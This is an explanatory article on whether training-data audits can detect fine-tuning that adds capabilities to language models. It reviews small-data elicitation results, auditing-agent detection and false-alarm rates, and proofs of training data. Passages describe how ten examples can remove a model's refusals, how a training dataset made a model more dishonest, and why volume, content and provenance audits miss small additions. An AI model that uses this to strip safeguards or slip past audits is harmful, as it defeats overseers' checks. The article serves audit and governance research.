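# Can training-data audits detect fine-tuning that adds capabilities to AI models?

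## What is a training-data audit, and what would it have to find?

A training-data audit is any check of how much data an AI model was trained on, what the data contained, or where it came from. The idea appeals to regulators because a model gets its abilities from training, and a person can read a dataset but not the billions of numbers that make up the finished model.

Suppose a developer takes a language model trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains it a little further on 800 mathematics problems with worked solutions. An inspector must then decide whether anything important changed.

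In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 problems and reported a score of 57.1% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Earlier fine-tuned models had scored 6.5% with about a hundred times as much data. This isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, because the 6.5% belongs to other models, not to the same model before its extra training. The researchers' explanation is that the model already knew the mathematics and the examples only showed it how to use it. Training that makes a model use an ability it already had but did not show is called elicitation. Even if elicitation explains only part of the result, an inspector who dismissed 800 problems as too few to matter could have missed a large change.

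### How a model gets trained

Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large and general collection of text. For example, it learns to give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on a family of fully open models, shows the current scale. The team trained the flagship on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of carefully chosen material with the same objective. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller open family pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

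Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than the original training, to change what it does or how well it does it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies example inputs paired with outputs for the model to imitate. Here, each example is a competition problem with its full solution, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make such solutions more likely.

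Fine-tuning uses far less data than pre-training, but the amount can still be large. The K2 flagship's supervised fine-tuning used 330 billion tokens, about 2% of its pre-training total. If we assume a generous 10,000 tokens for each of the 800 worked problems, they add up to 8 million tokens, which is one part in 1.9 million of the flagship's pre-training data and one part in 41,000 of its supervised fine-tuning data.

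In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), by contrast, the model attempts problems and an automatic check rewards it when the answer is acceptable. If the right answer to a problem is 204, for example, the model writes eight attempts, called rollouts, a program compares each final answer with 204, and the update makes the successful attempts more likely. *WildTrace* (2026) describes this group size of eight in the reinforcement training of an Olmo 3 model. OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes the same loop of sampling several responses, scoring them and updating the model.

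In this scheme, the developer supplies the problems and a way to check the answers, and the model generates the solutions it then trains on. An auditor who asks for "the dataset" may therefore receive a short list of problems, because most of the training text was generated during the run. The length of that list is also a poor guide to how much computing the run used. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to build Olmo 3, found that generating rollouts took more time and energy than updating the model on them.

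An adapter (the common kind is called LoRA) is a small set of added parameters that the developer trains while the original model stays fixed, so an inspection has to cover the adapter as well as the original model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 150 prompt-and-response pairs at a time.

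### Capability, willingness and traits

Fine-tuning can change what a model can do, what it will do when asked, and what traits it shows, so whether anything important changed is a separate question for each.

A capability is something a model can do, such as solving a competition problem, and test scores measure it. Willingness is whether the model answers a request or refuses it. Companies train their models to refuse certain requests, but a little further training can undo this. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which ten examples were enough to make a model answer harmful questions. Ten examples can hardly have taught the model the answers, so it must already have been able to give them.

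A trait is a pattern of behaviour that can appear in situations that have little to do with the subject of the training data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues mention a dataset of outdated bird names that made a model respond as if it were living in the 19th century. They also mention a business-skills dataset, used to train Anthropic's commercial model Claude Opus 4.7, that turned out to make the model more dishonest.

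Fine-tuning that removes refusals can be hard to distinguish from fine-tuning that adds capabilities. If a model refuses half the questions on a chemistry test, removing its refusals will raise its score even though it has learned no chemistry. An auditor who sees the score go up has to work out whether the model learned chemistry or stopped refusing.

Most research on detection concerns willingness and traits. Egler and colleagues, for example, built an auditing agent, a language model with tools for reading the fine-tuning data and questioning the model before and after fine-tuning. They tested it on eight hostile fine-tunes from the literature. To confirm that each fine-tune worked, they had counted how often the resulting model gave harmful answers. They instructed the agent to look for lost refusals and for misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies introduced by training.

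The study's comparison set has five harmless fine-tunes, including one on proteins and their role in disease and one on Kashmiri, a language with little available training text. These two look most like added capabilities, and treating them as harmless is correct for the study's purpose. But the agent's success rate therefore measures how well it finds lost refusals and bad behaviour, and is very little evidence of whether it would notice a model that had become much better at mathematics.

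### What each kind of audit would need to observe

A volume audit measures how much data or computation a training run used. Some proposals allow for a developer who might lie. In Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the developer saves the training code, the sequence of data batches and periodic snapshots of the model, so that a verifier can later check the claimed run against them. To catch the 800 problems, a volume audit would need a measurement precise enough to detect one part in many thousands, and a reason to care about so small a quantity. It would also overlook the work of selecting the problems. In the *LIMO* experiment, researchers cut a pool of tens of millions of problems down to 817 by running several other models on the candidates.

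A content audit involves reading or classifying the examples, either all of them or a sample. The examples read would have to include the added problems, and the reader would have to recognise what training on them does. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) distinguishes data that is a problem simply because it is in the dataset, such as private records or copyrighted text, from data that is a problem because of its effect on the trained model. A simple pattern search will find a social security number, but nothing in a worked geometry problem marks it as a concern. If it matters at all, it is only because of the combined effect of training on it and several hundred similar problems.

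A provenance audit checks where data came from and whether the records of it are complete. To detect added capabilities, it would have to show that the developer trained on nothing else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust that would license training data, gives the example of a developer who trains first on a privately collected dataset and then on the trust's approved one. The records of the approved data could be flawless and still omit the private dataset. Checking content has the same limit, as Reuel and colleagues point out, because showing that a dataset is clean does not show that the developer trained on it. An auditor would want a proof of training data, which *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines as a protocol by which a developer convinces a verifier that given data produced given model weights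 (the model's parameters).

### Who is doing the auditing

How far any of this is possible depends on what the auditor gets to see.

Several companies have let customers upload examples and get back a tuned version of the company's model, so the company has the training data and both the original and tuned models. Microsoft says its Azure service runs two automatic checks. The first screens the uploaded data for categories of harm, such as violence and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much harmful content. The second tests the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. Eight hundred mathematics problems should pass both checks, since neither tests for mathematical ability.

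The provider of a fine-tuning service is the best-placed auditor, but OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve service. It told developers on 7 May 2026 that it was restricting access, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to create new jobs, according to its *Deprecations* page. When someone downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on their own machines, there is no provider to audit the data.

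A regulator that receives a developer's summary has much less information. Some disclosure laws require such a summary, which describes the training data in general terms without including the examples. The 800 problems might take up half a line, or be covered by an entry that says "mathematics". Reuel and colleagues note that outsiders without the data have to rely on the model's behaviour, for instance by estimating from its responses whether a particular text was in the training set, and they judge the existing methods not robust. They also list reasons developers withhold data: copyright, the cost of compiling it, trade secrets and, in some cases, the awkwardness of revealing that they knowingly trained on illegally collected material.

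Another kind of inspector must allow for undisclosed data. Choi and colleagues consider, among other cases, countries that do not trust each other's claims about militarily significant systems. Their inspector may see material including the training data, the code and intermediate snapshots of the model, but cannot take any of it on trust. They assume the developer will lie whenever it expects to get away with it.

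An inspector could in principle repeat the entire training run and compare results. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this regularly would need as much computing as every AI developer combined. Even then, the comparison wouldn't be exact, because random noise in the hardware keeps two runs on the same data from ending in identical weights. That leaves partial checks, which need less computing. Choi and colleagues concede that such a check is nearly certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few data points, and they aim instead to catch lies about a substantial fraction of the data. An addition of 800 problems to trillions of tokens is far smaller than that.

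### Detection rates and false alarms

An auditor in any of these positions gets a score rather than a yes or no, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. The detection rate is the share of real cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold generally raises both, so a detection rate means very little without the false positive rate.

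Egler and colleagues' agent gives every fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. With all its tools, it caught 56.2% of the hostile cases at a false positive rate of 1%. When it could only view the training data, it caught 23.1% at the same false positive rate.

One percent sounds small. Whether it is depends on how rare the real cases are. If a fraction $p$ of all jobs is hostile, the detection rate is $d$ and the false positive rate is $f$, then the share of alarms that are real is

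$$\frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}$$

Take a provider with 10,000 jobs (an invented number) and the better of the two detectors:

| Hostile jobs among 10,000 | Hostile jobs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 6 | about 100 | 5% |
| 100 | about 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 90 | 86% |

In the top row, staff investigate about 106 customers to find six who meant harm, and the detector misses four others. With the data-only detector, they would find two, with the same hundred false alarms. The detector is equally good in every row; the rows differ only in how common misuse is, and serious misuse is presumably rare.

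The 1% figure is imprecise because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models, twenty for each of five datasets. If the threshold is strict enough to rule out that false alarm, the detection rate of the full set of tools drops from 56.2% to 6.2%. Egler and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the high scores for harmless models were justified. The Kashmiri fine-tune, for example, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests.

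An audit for added capabilities first needs a definition of a false positive. Customers usually fine-tune a model to make it better at something, so a detector that flagged every gain in ability would flag nearly every successful job. The inspector with the 800 problems needs a rule that specifies which abilities are of concern and how much improvement counts. Without one, the inspector could correctly find that the model got much better at competition mathematics and still not know whether anything important had changed.

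## How little data can raise a model's performance?

In the *LIMO* experiment, the model's score on AIME rose from 16.5% to 57.1% after its extra training. AIME has 30 problems, so the model went from solving about five to about seventeen.

Ye and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba. To see what larger datasets would do, they also fine-tuned it on two public collections of worked solutions. The scores are percentages from the first version of their paper:

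| Fine-tuning data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, mostly easier than AIME's, and GPQA consists of hard science questions.

The 6.5% in the better-known comparison is the score of the model trained on 100,000 NuminaMath examples. That training made the model worse, which Ye and colleagues attribute to poor solutions in the data, so beating it proves little. OpenThoughts is a stronger baseline, and training on the 817 problems beat it by only seven points on AIME, but with less than 1% as many examples. The 817 problems also raised the model's GPQA score by almost 19 points, although they were all mathematics.

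Small fine-tuning sets were already known to change a model's style. LIMA, a 2023 experiment, used 1,000 examples to make a base model (one fresh from pre-training) answer like an assistant. Ye and colleagues argue that LIMA mostly changed format and tone, while their own examples brought out multi-step reasoning. They say this works only if the model's pre-training included a lot of mathematics and the model has room to write long answers.

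### Where the 817 examples came from

The small dataset took a lot of work to make. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and discarded those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. They then ran stronger models several times on the remaining problems and kept those where the success rate was below a threshold. Finally, they sampled from these to get a range of topics and difficulty.

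The solutions came from official answer keys, human experts and other AI models, including DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoner than the model being trained. The researchers read the correct solutions together and identified what the good ones had in common, such as extra detail at the hard steps and frequent checking. They then used rules and a language model to select solutions with these features. Training cut off each example at 16,384 tokens, so the dataset held at most 13.4 million tokens.

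Two follow-up experiments show how much this selection mattered. In one, LIMO sorted the available solutions to 500 of the problems into five levels of quality. A model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than one trained on the worst, with the same problems and number of examples. In the other, DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions and only the problems changed. Replacing 500 easy problems with 500 from past AIME papers improved accuracy by a reported 16%, to 51.5%. Most of LIMO's result can therefore be obtained by training on 500 old exam problems with solutions from a strong model.

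The same 817 examples improved an older model far less. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat has the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but its pre-training data was weaker, especially in mathematics and code. After identical fine-tuning, it scored 10.0% on AIME and about 60% on MATH500. So the dataset alone was not enough to predict the newer model's 57.1%.

### Training on a single problem

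Reinforcement learning can raise performance with even less data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialised in mathematics, on one problem. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave nearly the same scores, 73.6% and 35.9%.

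Another problem from the pool worked almost as well, and it isn't hard. The pressure $P$ of wind on a sail varies with the sail's area $A$ and the cube of the wind speed $V$, so $P = kAV^3$. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. How fast is the wind when the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds? The first figures give $k = 1/256$, and the second give $V^3 = 2048$, so $V$ is about 12.7 miles per hour.

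Before this training, the model could already do nearly all of the problem. Out of 128 attempts, 57.8% gave 12.7 or 12.70 as the final answer. Only 6.3% gave 12.8, the slightly wrong answer listed in the dataset. Correcting the listed answer to 12.7 made little difference to the training result.

Wang and colleagues found this problem by first training on all 1,209 and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each one fluctuated during training. The ranking mattered little, so finding a useful problem doesn't depend much on having the full dataset. When they trained on fourteen problems one at a time, from the top, middle and bottom of the list, twelve raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. Another, which had a wrong answer on file, still added 18 points, and the last, which was so hard that the model almost never earned a reward, added 9.

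### How one problem can keep training a model

A model can keep learning from a single problem because it writes new attempts at every step, and the training signal comes from comparing those attempts with one another.

Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and had the model answer each copy eight times, which makes 1,024 rollouts per step. An attempt earns a reward $r$ of 1 if its final answer matches the one on file and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm, GRPO, then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the other seven in its group:

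$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight is right. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right attempt gets an $A_i$ of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the group contributes nothing to this part of the update.

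So the training requires a problem that the model gets right only some of the time. The sail problem meets this condition from the start. If 6.3% of attempts give 12.8, about 40% of the groups, or roughly 50 in the first step, contain at least one rewarded attempt.

The average over the six benchmarks kept rising after the model had learned to answer 12.8 almost every time. Its accuracy on the sail problem came close to 100% within 100 steps, and the benchmark average rose another 3.4 points between step 100 and step 1,540. With the other problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an entropy term, which rewarded the model for varied output, so it kept making an occasional mistake. One wrong attempt among seven right ones gets −2.65, a strong push away from whatever the model had just tried. Without the entropy term, the scores improved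 little after about step 150. They call their account of why this helps on *other* problems a hypothesis and leave the proper analysis to future work.

The sail run reached its best MATH500 score at step 1,860, after the model had written about 1.9 million answers to one question. At up to 3,072 tokens per answer, these could total 5.9 billion tokens, several hundred times the most that the LIMO dataset could contain. Wang and colleagues say that the method doesn't save computation and may need more.

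Late in the run, the model's reasoning about the sail also became a mixture of the correct calculation and meaningless fragments in several languages. Its answers to the test problems stayed readable, and 74% were correct.

A long run isn't always necessary, though. One number-theory problem gave its best MATH500 result, a gain of 28 points, after only 20 steps.

### How much of the gain is just finishing the answer?

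At least for the smallest model, a large part of the gain came from learning to finish answers and format them correctly. Before training, about 40% of its responses on MATH500 trailed off into repetition, and it often gave no final answer in the form the grading program accepts. A model can lose many points this way without being bad at mathematics.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues repeated the training on the sail problem but rewarded any answer the program could read, right or wrong. That alone raised the MATH500 score from 36.0% to 65.4%. Rewarding correct answers, with the settings that gave the best overall average, raised it to 72.8%. So learning to finish with a readable answer could account for about four-fifths of the gain on MATH500 and about two-thirds of the gain in the six-benchmark average.

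They also checked whether the model had been reaching the right answers before training but writing them in the wrong place. A second language model looked for the correct answer anywhere in each response. It found 35.8% correct before training and 74.6% near the end. These figures are almost the same as the grading program's, so the untrained model really was failing to reach the answers.

Some other results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the problem teaches mathematics. Trained with no reward, only encouragement to vary its output, the model reached 63.4% in 20 steps. Placing the sail problem and a solution in the prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter version's MATH500 score from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training, compared with 79.2% after training on the problem.

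Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability was already in the base model. That seems right for most of the gain here, though it may not hold for fine-tuning in general. The gain still matters, because someone who uses the model gets about twice as many correct answers as before.

The reported scores are also a little too high. For the main results, the researchers saved the model at many points during training and reported the version with the best average on the six benchmarks, so they used the same benchmarks to select the model and to evaluate it. They did the same for the runs on 1,209 problems, so the comparison between training on one problem and training on many is still roughly fair.

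### One problem and many subjects

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, tested whether training on a single problem could improve a model's performance outside mathematics. They had several strong models write roughly 500 problems that combine physics, chemistry and biology, and kept the answers that the models agreed on. Another model then listed the mathematical skills each problem requires, and they chose the problem with the broadest range of skills.

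The problem asks how many photons of violet light would supply enough energy to break all 30 hydrogen bonds in a piece of DNA with 11 base pairs. The recorded answer is 2. With the constants given in the problem, two photons supply about 0.25% too little energy, so strictly the answer should be 3. As with the sail, the training worked despite the slightly wrong answer.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose base model, on this problem for 140 steps, with 2,048 rollouts per step. They compared it with the same model trained on 8,000 problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics. The model trained on the single problem averaged 30.8% over eight subject areas, while the model trained on 8,000 problems averaged 19.5%. The two scored about the same in mathematics, and almost all of the difference came from other subjects, such as biology, where they scored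 54.2% and 31.4% respectively.

The corresponding average for the untrained model was 6.4%, which would make this a nearly fivefold improvement, but that baseline is probably too low. On a sample of questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the untrained model scored 4.7% and the model trained on the DNA problem 38.4%. On the full exam, the scores were 30.3% and 37.6%. The trained model did about equally well both times, so the larger gain on the sample comes from the untrained model's low score there. Li and colleagues based that score on 64 randomly sampled attempts at each question, whereas they gave the trained model a single attempt in which it always chose the likeliest next token. The full exam's gain of about seven points is the safer figure. That is still more than the 1.4 points the model gained on the full exam from training on the 8,000 mathematics problems.

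The choice of problem mattered more for Li and colleagues than for Wang and colleagues. Training on the sail problem, which had worked well in mathematics, left the full MMLU-Pro score slightly below the untrained model's. Li and colleagues also trained separately on one ordinary problem from each of seven branches of school mathematics. Six of these problems produced MATH500 scores of around 70%, but the geometry problem produced 26.6%.

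The science in the DNA problem seems to have contributed little to the improvement. Li and colleagues rewrote the problem as pure mathematics, with abstract symbols in place of the bases and "cost units" in place of the bonds. Training on that version alone gave an average of 29.4%, compared with 30.8% for the original, and both versions improved the model's biology score. When they kept the science but filled in most of the calculations, the average was 26.6%.

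### Where it stops working

The results so far come mostly from the Qwen family, and mostly from models that had already seen a great deal of mathematics. Wang and colleagues tried the sail problem on other models too. These are averages over their six mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Before training | Sail problem only | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
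| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

For the two mathematics base models in the top rows, training on one problem produced about 90% of the gain from training on the whole pool. For the others, it produced about 60%. Meta's Llama gained very little from either one problem or the whole pool, and its training runs were unstable.

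Li and colleagues found a clearer failure with OctoThinker-8B, a Llama model with additional training on long reasoning texts. Training on 8,000 mathematics problems raised its MATH500 score from 8.6% to 73.0%, so the model had plenty of room to improve. Training on the DNA problem raised the score to only 14.0%.

What separates these cases? Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that it is how good the model already is at the task, which they call model-task alignment. They measure it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

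$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

A model can have a low score on single attempts and a high pass@k, which means that it can solve the problems but does so unreliably. For instance, a model with 2 correct answers in 16 attempts has a pass@4 of 0.45. Comparing attempts is also most informative when a model is unreliable in this way.

Wu and colleagues tested two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics and several kinds of logic puzzle. They conclude that one-problem training and similar shortcuts work mainly where the model is already strong, and fail to produce substantial learning where it is weak. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a full dataset and correct answers, worked in both situations, and raised Qwen's score on one set of logic puzzles from 1.5% to 42.6%. They add that one-problem training generally helps with the specific task the problem comes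 from, so it doesn't fail completely on unfamiliar tasks.

Another possible explanation for the Qwen results is that the models' pre-training data included the test questions. Wu and colleagues checked this by giving each model the first 60% of a MATH500 problem and asking it to continue. Qwen reproduced the rest word for word in 21.2% of cases, and Llama in 3.8%. Qwen is unlikely to have guessed the exact wording that often, so its training data very likely included some of the problems, and part of its improvement on MATH500 could be better recall.

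Prior exposure can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen on a type of puzzle that it could already solve fairly well and for which they found no sign of prior exposure. Even random rewards raised its score from 27.2% to 53.6%. That experiment used a full dataset rather than a single problem, but it also produced a large gain from surprisingly little useful information. The LIMO results also include a test that the model is less likely to have seen. Ye and colleagues took problems in Chinese from the 2024 Chinese high school mathematics league, while their 817 training examples contained no Chinese. The score rose from 27.3% to 75.4%.

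It is less clear whether the result holds for larger models. The largest model in the one-problem experiments has 14 billion parameters. Training it on the DNA problem raised its average score across all of Li and colleagues' benchmarks from 28.0% to 34.8%, slightly more than training on the 8,000 mathematics problems did. Wang and colleagues wanted to try a 32-billion-parameter model but lacked the computing power. They also didn't test programming, and Li and colleagues kept to problems that draw on mathematical skills.

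A bigger model might have more unused ability for a few examples to bring out. But most of the large gains came from base models, which no one had yet trained to answer questions properly. The fifth row of the table is the same mathematics model as the first, after Alibaba's own fine-tuning. It started at 35.6%, about the score the base model reached after training on a single problem, and the sail problem added only 1.5 points. The developer of a finished commercial model has probably already made many of the gains that take little data, so someone starting from that model would probably need more effective data than the sail problem.

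## How much data does it take to teach a model something it never learned?

The models that improved so much from 817 examples, or from a single problem, had already been trained on a lot of mathematics. Teaching is training that gives a model knowledge or skill it lacked. It should take more data than elicitation, because the data has to supply the knowledge as well as train the model to use it.

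An inspector can't tell from test scores taken before the training which of the two a developer is about to do. Two models could each score 25% on a chemistry exam with four options per question, which is what guessing would give. One has never seen any chemistry, while the other was pre-trained on many chemistry textbooks but answers "A" to everything. A few dozen examples might stop the second model from always answering "A", and its score would jump. The first model would still be guessing after training on the same examples.

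Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model can score the same before fine-tuning whether an ability is latent or absent, and that fine-tuning can raise accuracy in both cases. They propose measuring how much information the model takes in during fine-tuning.

### Counting the bits

Their measure, excess description length (EDL), treats a model's predictions as a way of compressing the answers. If the model assigns the correct answer a probability of $p$, an efficient code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits to record it. That is 1 bit when $p$ is 1/2, 4 bits when $p$ is 1/16, and almost none when $p$ is close to 1.

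Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer, in a code based on the model's prediction, and both of them train their copies on it. She then sends the next answer in a code based on the updated model, and so on. The answers get cheaper to send as the model learns, and at the end Bob has the same trained model as Alice. The number of bits she has sent is the description length:

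$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is its answer, and $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the model's weights after training on the first $i-1$ examples.

Some of those bits are of no use for any other question. Mistakes in the answer key cost bits to send, for instance, and teach nothing. To remove them, Donoway and colleagues subtract the number of bits that the final model would still need for $n$ new examples of the same kind:

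$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n \, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

$L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average loss on a new answer after training. If the answers are random, the final model predicts new ones no better than the original model did, so the EDL is about zero however long the training lasts.

One of the paper's toy models shows how a single example can make a large difference. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on how it interprets the task. Suppose there are 16 possible interpretations, all equally likely, and each leads to a different reply. The first correct answer takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits to encode and rules out 15 of them. Every later answer takes no bits, because only one interpretation is left. The EDL is therefore 4 bits whether the model trains on one example or a thousand.

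Teaching looks different. In another of their toy models, a learner has to meet every concept in a subject before it can generalise. To put numbers on this, suppose that a model has to learn 1,000 unrelated facts, that each has 16 possible answers, and that the training examples cover the facts at random. A fact costs 4 bits when it first comes up and nothing after that. These are the expected results:

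| Training examples | Facts covered | EDL for the single rule (bits) | EDL for the 1,000 facts (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 95 | 4 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 4 | 1,058 |
| 7,485 | 999 | 4 | 3,981 |

With the rule, all of the improvement comes from the first example. With the facts, 100 examples help very little, because nine out of ten test questions concern facts those examples don't cover. The information gained per example rises from 0.19 bits at 100 examples to 1.06 at 1,000, then falls to 0.53 as repeats become common. Donoway and colleagues regard an initial rise like this as the characteristic sign that a model is being taught something new.

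In real training, a model often has to learn the format of an answer as well as its content, as in the one-problem experiments. The model learns the format quickly, so the early part of a run can look like elicitation even if the rest is teaching. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer. They also note that the EDL depends on the training algorithm. They offer the toy models as illustrations and leave the experimental tests to a companion paper.

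An auditor couldn't calculate the EDL from a dataset alone, because the calculation requires the losses from the model's first pass through the data and a test of the finished model on new examples. The EDL also depends on the model the developer started from, as LIMO's results did.

### What the model can already reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a finite budget of attempts, search and computation. They distinguish elicitation, which makes behaviours within this set more reliable, from capability creation, which adds behaviours to it.

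The word "practically" matters because a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so in principle it could write a correct answer to anything by luck.

They show the difference with a standard result about reinforcement learning. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and under such a penalty the ideal trained model is

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, p_0(y \mid x) \, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

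where $p_0$ is the original model's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose correct responses earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^5$, or about 148. A model that was right 1% of the time will be right 60% of the time. A model that was right once in a billion attempts will be right about once in seven million, and nobody will notice the improvement.

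Li and Liu count the jump from 1% to 60% as elicitation because anyone who made a few hundred attempts would have seen the behaviour before training, though the jump could easily be mistaken for a new ability. Other behaviours would require the model to take several unlikely steps in a row, and some are out of reach altogether. Training can add those only if it brings in something from outside, such as new information, a search procedure or the use of tools.

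It may matter whether the developer used supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, although some researchers think it doesn't. Reinforcement learning may only amplify what a model already does occasionally, while supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can teach it behaviour it would never have produced. Some of the LIMO solutions came from a stronger model, so the dataset's small size doesn't prove that the whole gain came from drawing out abilities the model already had.

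The weakness of this account is that it provides no fixed measurement. Li and Liu acknowledge that the boundary depends on the base model, the sampling method, the test and the budget. For example, a behaviour that appears once in a thousand attempts is unlikely to appear in ten attempts but almost certain to appear in ten thousand.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or select them?

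Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning usually teaches a model new capabilities or makes it better at using those it already has. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute. Much of it concerns a finding by Yue and colleagues (2025) that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get enough attempts at each problem. If the base model can eventually solve the same problems, the training has mostly made it find those solutions in fewer attempts.

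Zhang and colleagues looked for the token choices that account for a trained model's higher score. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. On 120 AIME problems, the base model got 10.0% of its attempts right and the trained version got 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, which was at about 4% of positions. This raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

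About a third of the full gain came from the opening word. The trained model usually starts with "Alright", and when the researchers made the base model start the same way, with no further help, its score rose to 13.2%. The later substitutions contributed more, and the researchers found no simple replacement for them. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not have the same effect, and neither did using the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement, which gave 14.7%.

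These results favour selection, since the base model wrote 96% of each solution. But the solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so each one contained about 250 borrowed tokens on average, and the results don't show that the base model could have solved the problems without them.

The results for repeated attempts also point towards selection. With 256 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems at least once, while the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5%. Training made the model more likely to succeed on any one attempt, but it also made the attempts more alike, so the model failed to solve some problems that more varied attempts would eventually have solved.

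Whichever side is right, these experiments reveal little about how much data it takes to teach a model a new subject, because the base model had already learned a good deal of mathematics. Measuring the amount requires a model that hasn't learned the subject.

### Language models without the biology

Researchers can make a model that never learned a chosen subject by removing material on it from the pre-training data, a method called data filtering. They train one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, then measure how much further training the first needs to match the second.

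A model can still learn a little about a subject after documents about it are filtered out of the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from short quotations in those documents. A filter that removes documents about a subject can leave similar fragments behind.

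In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used the largest language models in these experiments. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They searched for suspect documents with a list of keywords, and in one version checked some of them with a small classifier. The stricter version removed between 8% and 9% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

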